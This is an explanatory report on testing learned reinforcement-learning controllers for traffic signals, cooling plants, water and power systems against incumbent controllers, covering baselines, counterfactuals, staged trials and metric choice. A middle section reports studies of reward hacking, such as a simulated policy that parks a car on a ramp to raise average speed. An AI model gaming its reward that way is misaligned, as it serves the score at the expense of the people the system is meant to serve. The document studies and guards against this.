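# Evaluating learned reinforcement-learning controllers for real-world infrastructure before deployment

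## Learned controllers, the controllers they would replace, and what a test must show

Traffic signals, cooling plants, pumping stations and power grids run under automatic control. A controller reads its sensors, computes a setting and sends it to the equipment, repeating this every few seconds or minutes for years. Engineers wrote most of the rules these controllers follow. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that finds such rules by trial and error. An algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that score well. Researchers and companies have proposed or tried it for traffic lights, variable speed limits, commercial cooling, water works and electricity networks.

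A city or utility that considers a learned controller already has a controller that works. The useful question is whether the learned controller would do better at that site than the incumbent controller, meaning the one in use there before any trial. The operator needs to know this before the new software runs a whole network, and most of the difficulty is in finding out.

### One control step at a junction and at a chiller plant

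In reinforcement learning, the state is the set of readings available at a given moment, and an action is a setting that the controller can send to the equipment. The reward is the number that training tries to maximise, and the policy is the learned rule that turns readings into actions. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, treat "policy" and "feedback controller" as names for the same thing, a function from the system's state to a control input. A learned controller therefore does the same job as any other, but engineers arrive at it differently and differ in how much they know about it afterwards. The most common variety, model-free reinforcement learning, uses no model of how the system behaves. Schoellig and colleagues write that it needs little prior knowledge but a lot of data, and that it has no intrinsic guarantee of stability or safety.

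Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, built a policy for a simulated crossroads with ten approach lanes and eight signal phases (a phase is a timing unit for one or more movements, such as the eastbound left turn). At each decision, the state consists of 18 numbers, which are the vehicle count in each lane and the time for which each phase has been green. The action is the next pair of compatible phases to serve, from eight possible pairs. The software masks out pairs that are unavailable at that moment because a green must last its minimum time and clearance intervals must separate conflicting traffic. A neural network assigns probabilities to the remaining pairs, and one of them is sent to the signals. After traffic moves, the reward is the negative of the total delay in seconds for all vehicles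 on the approaches, divided by 300. For example, ten cars delayed by 30 seconds each give a reward of −1.

Training maximises a discounted sum of present and future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number just below one. Kwesiga and colleagues set γ at 0.99, so a reward 100 decisions away counts for about 37% of one received now. A policy trained this way can learn to allow a short queue now to avoid a long one later.

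A chiller plant makes cold water for a building's air conditioning and rejects the heat outdoors, usually through cooling towers. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane used a learned controller to run two such plants. Every five minutes, the software read 50 sensor values and chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers running. It generated up to 100,000 candidate combinations of settings. For each one, ten neural networks predicted the plant's power use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. The software discarded every combination likely to breach a limit and ranked the rest by predicted power use, with a penalty where the ten networks' predictions differed.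 It normally sent the best combination to the building management system, which ran its own safety checks and could change the action before it reached the equipment. The reward was the negative of the energy the plant consumed in each five-minute interval.

The policy found a trade-off that the hand-written rules handled coarsely. Running the cooling towers harder uses more power but gives the chillers colder water, and on many days the chillers save more than the extra power the towers use.

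Kwesiga and colleagues trained their policy in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, for 5,000 episodes of one simulated hour each. Getting as much experience at a real junction would take about seven months of round-the-clock traffic, and the policy's mistakes would delay real drivers. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their plants, so they started with less than a year of data logged under the existing rules, and their policy then continued learning from the live plant.

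The records were less useful for learning than their size suggests, because fixed rules had produced many of the same settings throughout, and no algorithm can learn the effect of a setting that nobody tried. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem at road junctions, where signals follow predefined plans and the logs therefore contain too little evidence of what a better or worse plan would do. The software therefore experimented on the live plants, taking a promising but uncertain action 5% of the time, or about 14 times in a full day.

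*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) separates online learning, which happens during a deployment, from offline learning, which happens between deployments. An evaluator has to find out which kind a controller uses. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so the policy at the end of their trial was not quite the same as the one at the start.

### The controllers already in place

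Most traffic signals belong to one of three families. Fixed-time signals repeat a preset plan and need no detectors. The US Federal Highway Administration's archived *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* recommends them for closely spaced downtown junctions with steady traffic. Engineers calculate separate plans for the morning peak, the evening peak and the hours between, but the plans become less effective as traffic changes over the years. The British Department for Transport's *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999) estimated the loss at about 3% a year.

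Actuated signals use fixed rules to respond to detected vehicles. A green runs for its minimum time, and each further vehicle that crosses the detector extends it. The green ends when the gap between vehicles exceeds a set length ("gap out") or, if someone is waiting on a conflicting approach, when it reaches its maximum time ("max out"). In the semi-actuated version, only the minor movements have detectors, and the main road stays green until a detector registers a vehicle on the side road.

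Adaptive signals go further by continually re-optimising their timings. SCOOT, a British system, places detectors well upstream, and a computer uses their readings to predict the queue at each stop line. At every change of stage, it can make the change 1 to 4 seconds earlier or later. Once per cycle, it can shift a junction's timing relative to its neighbours by 4 seconds. About every five minutes, it can also adjust the cycle length, aiming to keep the busiest junction in the area at 90% of saturation. SCATS, developed in Sydney, adjusts the same three quantities using detector data received at the end of each green, according to Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation*. Transport for NSW, which owns SCATS, reports on its *Who We Are* page that the system is used at more than 65,000 junctions in 218 cities.

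Adaptive signal control is still the exception in the United States. In a 2023 survey summarised in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025), 36% of state highway districts with signals and 21% of local agencies used it. Most of the districts that used it, and about half of the local agencies that did, had it at fewer than a quarter of their junctions.

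A study's result can depend on which existing controller it uses as the baseline. Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981) surveyed 62 signals in Glasgow and Coventry and found about 12% less delay under the SCOOT signal-control method than under up-to-date fixed-time plans. The Department for Transport later repeated that estimate and also gave a figure of 20% against a typical fixed-time system, whose plans have had time to become outdated. On these British averages, a learned policy that cut delay by 15% against a typical fixed-time system would have done worse than SCOOT. Kwesiga and colleagues complain that research on learned signals often uses fixed-time control as its main benchmark, although actuated control is the prevailing practice.

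In buildings, a learned controller would usually replace a rule-based "sequence of operations", a set of rules for when to switch equipment on and what targets to give it. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, describes one called trim and respond. Every two to five minutes, the controller counts cooling requests. A server cabinet above its critical temperature for two minutes counts as three requests, and one above the warning level counts as two. With no requests, the coolant target rises by 0.1 °C, which saves energy. With two or more, it falls by 0.3 °C per request. One overheated cabinet lowers the target by 0.9 °C, and it takes nine intervals without requests to reverse that. The target always stays between 18 and 30 °C. An engineer can read all of these rules in a minute, which is not possible with any learned policy.

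Model predictive control (MPC) is a more demanding baseline than fixed rules. It uses a model of the building to optimise over the next few hours, applies the first step of the resulting plan, then repeats the calculation with fresh readings. Luo and colleagues say its drawback is that someone has to develop, validate and maintain the model for each building. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) compares the two methods in home heating and cooling.

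Water systems run largely on level switches, feedback loops and human operators. A pump starts when the water in a tank falls to a set level and stops when it rises to a higher one. In a treatment plant, a feedback loop compares dissolved oxygen with a target and adjusts the speed of the air blowers. Storm gates follow level thresholds and a written procedure, and an operator can override both. On power grids, local devices such as transformer tap changers and capacitor banks act when voltage leaves a set band, while the control centre solves an optimisation problem every few minutes to dispatch generation at least cost within the limits of the lines. A learned pump schedule may only have to outperform simple level switching, which is much easier than outperforming the mature optimiser that a learned dispatcher would replace.

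### The comparison that nobody can observe

Suppose a plant uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours on Monday under a learned policy and 1,100 on Tuesday under the old rules. The policy saved 9% if both days had the same weather and occupancy, but they almost certainly did not. To know what the policy saved on Monday, the owner needs to know how much the plant would have used that day under the old rules. This is the counterfactual, the result at the same site on the same days, with the same weather and demand, under the other controller. It cannot be measured because only one controller can run the plant at a time.

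A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Let L be the energy that a given day would take under the learned policy and I the energy that it would take under the incumbent. Every day has both values, and the meter shows one of them. An evaluator who compares the two groups of days gets

observed difference = [average of L − I on the policy's days] + [average of I on the policy's days − average of I on the incumbent's days].

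The first bracket is the effect the owner is paying for. The second measures how much easier or harder the policy's days would have been regardless of the policy, and a run of cool weather can make it larger than any plausible saving.

Errors due to timing enter through that second bracket. Weather and building load are the obvious sources, which is why Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers day by day. Slower changes also matter, such as the scale and dirt that build up in a chiller over months and reduce its efficiency until a cleaning suddenly restores it. Temperature sensors also drift, and their readings jump when someone recalibrates them. If the chiller is cleaned between the "before" and "after" periods, the resulting efficiency gain looks the same as a gain from a better controller.

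The same algebra describes the errors that arise when controllers are compared across places instead of days. One district's junctions may be easier to run than another's. A result from part of a site may also fail to hold for the whole, and *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) states this problem in its title. The problem is physically plausible because a room that cuts its own cooling can draw some from neighbouring rooms through the walls, and their equipment then uses more energy.

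Even a perfect comparison can contain a metric error, because the measured quantity may not be what people care about. For example, the junction reward described above counts vehicle delay but not the time pedestrians spend waiting at the kerb.

Measured savings also depend on how well the existing controller is tuned. Trane tuned its rule-based sequence while preparing the buildings for the trial, and Luo and colleagues infer that their savings against an average plant would be larger than those they measured. They are probably right, but this also means that the owner of an average plant could get part of the saving by tuning the existing controller, without a learned one.

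### From the simulator to the live system

A junction has one set of lights, so it cannot give half of its drivers a new policy while the other half get the old one, the way a web company can try a new algorithm on 1% of its users. Data also accumulate slowly. A plant that logs every five minutes yields about 300 samples a day, and the facility managers in Luo and colleagues' trials expected the software to match the old rules within a few weeks. Because conditions kept changing, each variant of the software would have needed a long run of its own, so the team could not establish which of its design choices had helped. The people affected have not opted in either, including the occupants of the apartments, shops and clinic in a complex cooled by one of the two plants in those trials.

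For these reasons engineers move through stages in which mistakes become gradually more expensive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *LC-Opt* give slightly different versions, and the usual order runs like this:

1. Simulation adds volume: thousands of failures that hurt nobody, including surges and breakdowns that no operator would stage on purpose.
2. Recorded data add real sensors, weather and demand, though only as they unfolded under the incumbent.
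3. Shadow operation, in which the policy receives live readings and logs what it would have done while the incumbent stays in charge, adds a check that the software copes with the live feed and shows where the two controllers disagree.
4. A limited live trial adds the first measurement of what the policy does to real equipment and real people, on a small part of the system and behind a safety guard that can overrule it.
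5. Wider rollout adds the seasons that the trial missed, and the effects that learned controllers have on one another once they are neighbours.

*LC-Opt* adds tests on a small physical rig between simulation and shadow operation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* requires a tested way to return to the old controller before full deployment. Luo and colleagues had one. The plant accepted the software's settings only after an operator flipped a switch, and control returned to the old rules automatically if the software breached a limit by too much or produced no valid action.

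Luo and colleagues began their project without simulation, the usual first stage of testing, but far more projects stop early. Luo and colleagues note that most work on learned control of heating and cooling goes no further than simulation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in commercial uses such as pricing and matching, where many papers labelled "real-world" contain only simulator results or replays of old data.

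## Reward, test metric and public goal

Every learned controller has a test metric and a public goal as well as a reward. Evaluators use the test metric to compare the policy with the incumbent controller. The public goal is what residents, tenants or ratepayers want from the system, and usually nobody has written it as a formula. People tend to call all three "performance", but a controller can do well on one and badly on another.

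### How the three come apart

The reward differs from the test metric mostly for practical reasons. A learning algorithm needs a score at every decision, but a trip's travel time is not known until the trip ends. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (Song, Eder and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the negative of queue length as the reward to train controllers for three simulated junctions, with a decision every 17 seconds. It then compared the controllers by average travel time.

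Queue length is a sensible stand-in for waiting time. A car that queues for 10 seconds adds one to the count in each of those seconds, so queue length summed over time equals total waiting time. But the sum doesn't show how the waiting is divided among cars. The total is 1,000 vehicle-seconds whether 100 cars wait 10 seconds each or 99 cars wait 5 seconds each and one waits 505.

Some rewards are harder to relate to what residents experience. Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy for eight signals along a campus road. For each group at each signal, they multiply the number waiting by the longest current wait and scale the product. The penalty is an exponential of these values. If ten pedestrians are waiting at one mid-block crossing, the longest for 10 seconds, and the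 other crossings are empty, the penalty is about 22,000 points. One more second raises it to about 60,000. The steep penalty discourages long queues, but a city could not use a report that it fell by 38,000 points. Poudel and colleagues sensibly reported waiting times in seconds.

The gap between test metric and public goal has more to do with what is easy to count. Road detectors count vehicles. Suppose a change in timing saves 20 cars 10 seconds each, with 1.2 people per car, and costs one bus with 40 people aboard and 15 pedestrians 10 seconds each:

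vehicle delay saved = 20 × 10 − 1 × 10 = 190 vehicle-seconds

person delay saved = 20 × 1.2 × 10 − 40 × 10 − 15 × 10 = −310 person-seconds

The change reduces total vehicle delay but increases total person delay. With nine people on the bus, total person delay would stay the same. Kwesiga and colleagues' reward, the negative of vehicle delay divided by 300, would rise by 0.63, so training would push a policy towards this change.

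If the city tests that policy by comparing its total vehicle delay with the existing controller's, the test will probably show an improvement whether or not the reward was well chosen. Training searched for a policy that reduces delay, so measuring delay again can only show that the search worked. Neither the reward nor the test metric accounts for bus passengers or pedestrians. Engineers may also have tuned the existing controller for a different goal, which would tilt the comparison in the new policy's favor.

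To detect a bad reward, an evaluator needs to measure at least one quantity that training did not optimise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends that developers log real task metrics separately from the training reward. In the ride-hailing study *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025), for example, the reward combined the wait for a driver to be assigned with the wait for that driver to arrive. When the two were weighted at fixed ratios of 1:1 or 4:1, the reward rose throughout training. But in testing, some fixed ratios produced average waits of more than 1,300 seconds.

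### Nine proxies and a car that stopped on the ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how policies trained on flawed rewards perform on the real goal. They used simulations, where an experimenter can define the real goal and measure it, which a city can rarely do. They defined a "true reward" to represent that goal in each of four simulated environments, and wrote nine flawed proxies in total. They then trained policies on each proxy and measured the true reward those policies earned.

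| Simulation | Proxy used in training | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sharp change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | No | No |
| Highway traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Yes | Yes |
| Highway traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Highway traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 restrictions | Health cost penalised too little | No | No |
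| COVID-19 restrictions | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Movement given too little weight | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting included | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Medical risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward. Pan and colleagues sort the flaws into three types. In misweighting, the designer gives the right considerations the wrong weights. In an ontological error, the designer uses a different quantity to represent the same concept, such as speed for congestion. In a scope error, the designer measures the right thing over too small an area. Their example is a city that monitors speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

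They then made the policies more capable, mainly by enlarging the neural networks by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four cases, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain size because the policy had switched to a different strategy. Longer training could also reduce the true reward. In the Atari game, where the proxy gave smooth movement too little weight, the true reward first rose and then fell as training went on. A larger policy therefore needs its own tests before it replaces an approved one, even if both were trained on the same reward.

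The highway case is the clearest. In a traffic simulator, a ramp joins a busy road. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the policy sets the acceleration of the rest, based on their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead of and behind them. The designer wants short commutes without much hard acceleration, but the reward uses average speed in place of commute time. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars on the main road. Larger networks learned to keep their cars stopped on the ramp. Traffic on the main road then flowed freely, and average speed rose because the main road carried far more cars than the ramp.

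Suppose twenty cars are on the main road and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 23 metres per second. If it stops, the other twenty travel at 25 and the average is 500 ÷ 21, or 23.8, so the reward is higher. Over one kilometre, however, merging gives everyone a trip of about 43 seconds. Stopping gives twenty drivers a trip of 40 seconds, but the last driver is still on the ramp after five minutes, when the mean trip time is already 52 seconds and rising. A trial scored on average speed would rank these two policies in the wrong order.

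Pan and colleagues also tried to catch such policies without measuring the true reward. They tested three detectors that checked how far a policy's actions differed from those of a small, trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. When the reward used speed instead of commute time, the detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%, and measuring commute time directly would have been far more reliable.

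### When a good proxy stops being one

Choosing a proxy that correlates with the goal does not ensure that optimising it is safe. Pan and colleagues found that proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of their cases, including some in which optimising the proxy did damage.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a definition of reward hacking on this observation. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions produced by a base policy, which is some ordinary way of running the system. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Under an earlier definition, a proxy was safe only if it equalled the true reward up to scaling, which almost no practical reward does.

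For infrastructure, the obvious base policy is the incumbent controller. Reward hacking then means that training produced a controller that serves the public worse than the incumbent. The definition also explains why records from the incumbent cannot show that a reward is safe from hacking. In the highway merge, Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between average speed and short commutes, whereas Pan and colleagues found a negative one. Both findings can be correct, because Laidlaw's group measured the correlation under a model of human driving, in which hardly anyone parks on a ramp, and Pan's group measured it on policies in training. A city could find an excellent correlation in ten years of logs and still have no evidence about behaviour that never occurred in them.

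The proposed remedy is to keep the new policy near situations that the base policy also visits. Training maximises

J(π) − λ√χ²,  with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where J(π) is the policy's average discounted proxy reward, σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, and r is the correlation. The χ² term compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. It is zero if they behave identically. If a policy spends 10% of its time in a situation where the base policy spends 0.1%, that situation alone adds about 10. A better proxy needs less restraint: √(1 − r²) is 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.44 for 0.9.

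On the highway task, the true reward, in thousands, was −2.28 for the base policy and −57.38 for a policy trained on speed with no restraint. With the remedy it was −1.15, close to the −0.93 of a policy trained directly on the true reward. The effect is large, but Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for the strength of restraint that worked best, and finding that strength required the true reward.

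Later tests of the remedy had more mixed results. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reran it and reported scores on a scale where the reference policy gets zero. It scored 16.9 on the highway task but −1.04 on the pandemic task, where it produced the failure it was meant to prevent. More thorough training of the component that estimates the χ² term raised the pandemic score to 1.18. The paper's own method trains against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. It scored 1.25 on the pandemic task and 12.7 on the highway task, so the extra caution reduced performance somewhat on the highway.

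*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects the proxy reward instead. Someone compares runs of the learned policy with runs of a reference policy and marks the better of each pair, and an algorithm learns a correction from these choices. In three of four tasks, all but the highway, the method beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin at some stage. The choices came from a simulation with access to the true reward, and it is an open question whether traffic engineers watching recordings would give equally useful ones.

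These methods make a policy more likely to serve its purpose, but they don't measure whether it does. The evaluator still needs a metric that is closer to the public goal than the reward is.

### Traffic: counting people

Each of the usual traffic metrics is incomplete. Counting stops captures some of the fuel burnt in pulling away, but a controller can reduce stops by giving the main road long greens and keeping the side streets on red. Mean delay can fall while the longest wait grows, and less delay may attract more driving (induced traffic). Crashes at a single junction are too rare to measure in a short trial, so evaluators count near misses or conflicts instead, which are also proxies.

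*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 papers on learned control of several junctions. About a quarter based the reward on queue length alone. Two included emissions, two included pedestrians, and one included an index of collision risk.

Controllers that account for pedestrians can shorten waits for both pedestrians and vehicles, at least in simulation. Poudel and colleagues cut the average wait by up to 67% for pedestrians and 52% for vehicles compared with fixed-time signals. These reductions came at twice the measured demand, where the average wait fell from 6.0 to 2.0 seconds per pedestrian and from 42.6 to 20.5 seconds per vehicle. The percentage cut was larger for pedestrians, but each one saved less time than each vehicle. Because the road carries about eleven pedestrians for every vehicle, pedestrians gained about twice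 as much time in total.

The baseline makes the result look better, because seven of the eight simulated signals are at mid-block crossings that have no signals today and where drivers must yield. Compared with that existing layout, Poudel and colleagues found that pedestrian waits were about the same or slightly shorter, and vehicle waits were about 20% shorter at higher demand. Most of the 67% gain for pedestrians is therefore relative to signals that have not been installed. Safety may be the stronger argument for the signals, since the existing layout produced an average of up to 28 right-of-way conflicts in the simulations.

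Zhang and colleagues rewarded their policy, MA2B-DDQN, for keeping the number of delayed people low, with pedestrians, drivers and bus passengers weighted equally. They simulated three junctions in Melbourne, and the table gives their averages for a morning school run. The first plan uses Webster's formula, a standard way to calculate signal timings from traffic demand. The green-wave plan staggers the green lights so that a group of cars reaches each junction on green. CMRM is a learned controller from earlier work.

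| Controller | Delay per vehicle (s) | Wait per pedestrian (s) | Delay per traveller (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time, Webster's formula | 212 | 205 | 150 |
| Fixed-time, green wave | 173 | 351 | 128 |
| CMRM | 207 | 56 | 151 |
| MA2B-DDQN | 111 | 78 | 95 |

The last column counts only people waiting at a crossing or sitting in a vehicle below 5 km/h, which is probably why it can be lower than the other two.

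Switching from the first plan to the green wave cuts vehicle delay by 18% and delay per traveller by 14%, but pedestrians wait 71% longer. Measuring delay per traveller instead of per vehicle would not have revealed the longer waits, because there are enough people in the cars for their time savings to outweigh the pedestrians' added waiting. Of the ten controllers tested, CMRM has the shortest pedestrian waits and the highest delay per traveller.

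The main comparison in the Melbourne study uses the count of delayed people, which is also MA2B-DDQN's reward, so it is weak evidence that the reward was a good one. The separate columns for vehicle delay and pedestrian wait are more informative. MA2B-DDQN had the lowest vehicle delay in all seven scenarios, although its reward did not measure vehicle delay directly. It did not have the shortest pedestrian wait in any of the six scenarios with pedestrians.

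Evaluators also have to choose a definition of fairness, because researchers use several. *FairSCOSCA* (2026), which modifies conventional adaptive signals to make them fairer, lists earlier work that used the longest delay of any vehicle, the variation in waiting times, or the spread of delay relative to travel time. These measures can rank the same delays differently. A 3-minute delay in a 30-minute trip is longer than a 1-minute delay in a 5-minute trip, but it takes up 10% of the trip rather than 20%.

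Adding a fairness term to the reward need not make a controller much less efficient. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025), automated cars decide when to enter junctions they share with human drivers. A learned baseline without a fairness term left some vehicles waiting 270 to 437 seconds. Penalising uneven queues cut the longest waits by up to 63%, with no reported loss of overall efficiency. This penalty addresses fairness only among vehicles, so it would not have helped the pedestrians in Melbourne.

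### Energy and water

Controllers for buildings are usually rewarded for using less energy, and the easiest way to do that is to deliver less cooling. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by making their software keep 24 other quantities within limits. A trial needs a similar check on its results. Average temperature is a poor check, since a building that averages 22 °C may have half its rooms at 19 °C and half at 25 °C. Degree-hours outside the agreed range are a better measure, with two hours at 2 °C above the limit counting as four. Sensors also miss draughts and humidity, so occupants' reports of discomfort matter too, such as those from a trial in an Indiana house.

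A test metric can easily cover too little of the system. A chiller plant that sends out warmer water uses less power, but fans elsewhere in the building may have to run harder to compensate. If the meter covers only the plant, the metric leaves out the extra fan power.

Total kilowatt-hours also don't show when the building uses energy. Under a tariff of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour plus $15 a month for each kilowatt of peak demand, a policy that saves 50 kilowatt-hours a day saves $150 a month. If it also raises the peak by 50 kilowatts, by restarting several machines together on a hot afternoon, it adds $750 to that month's bill. A policy might also wear out equipment by switching a compressor on and off more often to save energy, or by constantly moving a transformer's tap changer to hold voltage steady, and the repair bill would arrive after the trial had ended.

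In water supply, the energy a pump needs is proportional to the height it lifts the water. At 75% efficiency, lifting 1,000 cubic metres by 50 metres takes about 182 kilowatt-hours, and by 45 metres about 164. A policy rewarded for low energy use can make that 10% saving by lowering the pressure, but residents on the top floor will notice the weaker flow. A policy rewarded for low cost will fill tanks when electricity is cheap, which is good practice up to a point, but water that stands too long in a tank loses its disinfectant.

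The harm from sewer overflows can be measured by their number or their total volume, and the two measures can rank outcomes differently. One overflow of 1,000 cubic metres is better by number than ten overflows of 50 cubic metres each, but worse by volume. Neither measure shows whether the sewage reached a bathing beach.

### Choosing the metrics before the trial

The standard advice is to use several metrics and name them in advance. This would have caught the green wave in Melbourne. It would have caught the stopped car only if somebody had listed commute time or delay on the ramp as a metric. People who overlook something when they write the reward can easily overlook it again when they write the test, so it helps to have different people write each, including some who walk or ride the bus.

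Hard limits on the controller address harms that an average would hide. A rule that no vehicle may wait more than three minutes would disqualify the policy that parks on the ramp, but it would still permit one that holds every ramp car for two minutes and fifty seconds. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints. The shift is still useful because a council can debate a three-minute limit but cannot sensibly debate the weights in a reward.

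Reporting results by group shows losses that an overall average can hide. In the bus example, the report would show that car occupants gain 10 seconds, while bus passengers and pedestrians each lose 10. Whether the change is worth making is still a political decision. Results for small groups are also less reliable, because an average over a dozen wheelchair users will fluctuate by chance.

A serious problem with a long list of metrics is that an evaluator can pick the most flattering one. Suppose a controller has no effect and each metric has a 5% chance of showing a false improvement. With ten independent metrics, the chance that at least one shows a false improvement is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Traffic metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Combining the metrics into one weighted score does not help if the evaluator can choose the weights after seeing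 the results.

The risk of wrongly declaring success depends more on the decision rule than on the number of metrics. Each added metric raises that risk if passing any one is enough, and lowers it if the controller must pass them all. But requiring a pass on every metric also makes a good controller more likely to fail by chance. With an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it passes all five only 33% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to require improvement on one primary metric and set a few limits on how much anything else may worsen, publishing all of these criteria before data collection begins. Evaluators could record them in Reward Reports, a proposed format for documenting reinforcement-learning systems. They should still report unforeseen harms, and treat unforeseen benefits as ideas to test in the next trial.

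For a junction, the rule might be that delay per traveller must fall and the average pedestrian wait may not rise by more than 10%. On the Melbourne school-run figures, a city that now uses the first fixed-time plan would reject the green wave and accept MA2B-DDQN. A city that now uses CMRM would reject MA2B-DDQN, because pedestrians would wait 39% longer.

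## Comparisons in simulation

In a simulator, an evaluator can run the incumbent controller and the learned policy under identical conditions, such as the same car arrivals or hourly weather. The evaluator can therefore measure how both perform over the same period, which nobody can do at a real site. The results apply to the real site only as far as the simulator behaves like it.

### How a comparison runs

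Kwesiga and colleagues followed the usual steps to simulate a crossroads. They first defined the network's lanes, permitted movements and signal phases. They then set the demand, using tables of how many vehicles per hour travel from each approach to each exit. They kept traffic between about 50% and 105% of the junction's capacity. Below that range, minimum greens largely determine the timings. Above it, most greens run to their maximum, so learned and actuated control both behave much like fixed-time control.

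Researchers normally calibrate the simulation next, adjusting the simulated drivers until they match real ones. Kwesiga and colleagues skipped this step because their junction is hypothetical, and left SUMO's driver settings at their defaults. They gave both controllers the same minimum greens and clearance intervals and ran each controller ten times, for two simulated hours per run. They discarded the first 15 minutes of each run, while traffic was still building up on the empty roads, and compared average delay for each movement.

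Runs differ because the simulator draws arrivals at random, starting from a number called the seed. Giving both controllers the same seeds makes the comparison much more precise. If σ_L and σ_I are the run-to-run standard deviations of delay under the learned and incumbent controllers, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

variance of the difference = σ_L² + σ_I² − 2ρσ_Lσ_I.

Suppose both standard deviations are 4 seconds. With unrelated seeds, ρ is zero and the difference has a standard deviation of 5.7 seconds. With shared seeds, ρ might be 0.8, and the standard deviation falls to 2.5 seconds. Over ten runs, the standard error of the average difference falls from 1.8 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

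### The main test beds

SUMO simulates each vehicle separately, using rules for following the car ahead and changing lanes. *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021) introduced RESCO, a set of standard signal-control tasks that run on SUMO. The tasks are built from existing models of Cologne and Ingolstadt, with a single junction, a corridor and a congested district from each city.

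BOPTEST provides detailed simulated buildings, each with a conventional controller for comparison and a fixed set of scores for energy, cost and discomfort. CityLearn simulates groups of buildings with batteries and other storage, and the controller's task is often to flatten their combined electricity demand. In Grid2Op, which came out of work at the French grid operator RTE, a controller reroutes power by switching lines and substation connections, and a blackout ends the run. The pystorms package simulates drainage networks whose valves a controller can open and close during storms. Researchers who schedule drinking-water pumps often use EPANET, a pipe-network simulator from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

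An evaluator has to choose a baseline, a set of test cases and a number of runs in any of these test beds.

### The same delay as a 34% or a 46% gain

Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, simulated a junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road using real hourly traffic counts. Average delay per vehicle was 27.2 seconds under the learned policy, 41.5 under actuated control and 50.7 under fixed-time control:

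gain over fixed-time control = (50.7 − 27.2) ÷ 50.7 = 46%

gain over actuated control = (41.5 − 27.2) ÷ 41.5 = 34%

Alsaqabi reports both figures. A city that already has actuated signals should ignore the 46%.

Evaluators should also check what "actuated" means. Alsaqabi's version sets the length of each green when it begins, at 15 seconds plus up to 45 more in proportion to the number of stopped vehicles. The green lasts 24 seconds with ten vehicles waiting and reaches its 60-second maximum with 50. An ordinary actuated signal can end a green early when a gap appears in traffic. Alsaqabi tuned the 50-vehicle threshold to minimise delay over the same 24 hours as the test, so the rule is unusual but well tuned. The gain over standard actuated logic could well be smaller than 34%.

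Kwesiga and colleagues used a more demanding baseline. They optimised the actuated timings separately for each demand pattern in Synchro, a commercial signal-timing program. The learned policy cut delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the traffic movement, on a demand pattern it had seen in training. However, it received a vehicle count for every lane, which would need video or connected vehicles, while actuated logic uses simpler detection. Some of the gain may therefore come from better sensors. Running a rule-based controller on the same counts would separate the effect of the sensors from that of the learned policy.

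A learned controller's advantage can almost disappear when it is compared with a mature adaptive system. In *A Model-based Deep Q-Learning Algorithm for Traffic Signal Timing Control*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied a junction in Suzhou, China, controlled by SCOOT, an adaptive system. Average delay was 144.5 seconds with the learned controller, 150.3 with SCOOT and 176.3 with a time-of-day plan from Synchro. They describe the learned controller as 3.9% better than SCOOT and 22% better than the plan.

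Those two percentages have different denominators. The 3.9% is the gain divided by SCOOT's delay, while the 22% is the gain divided by the learned controller's delay. Dividing the second gain by the plan's delay instead gives 18%.

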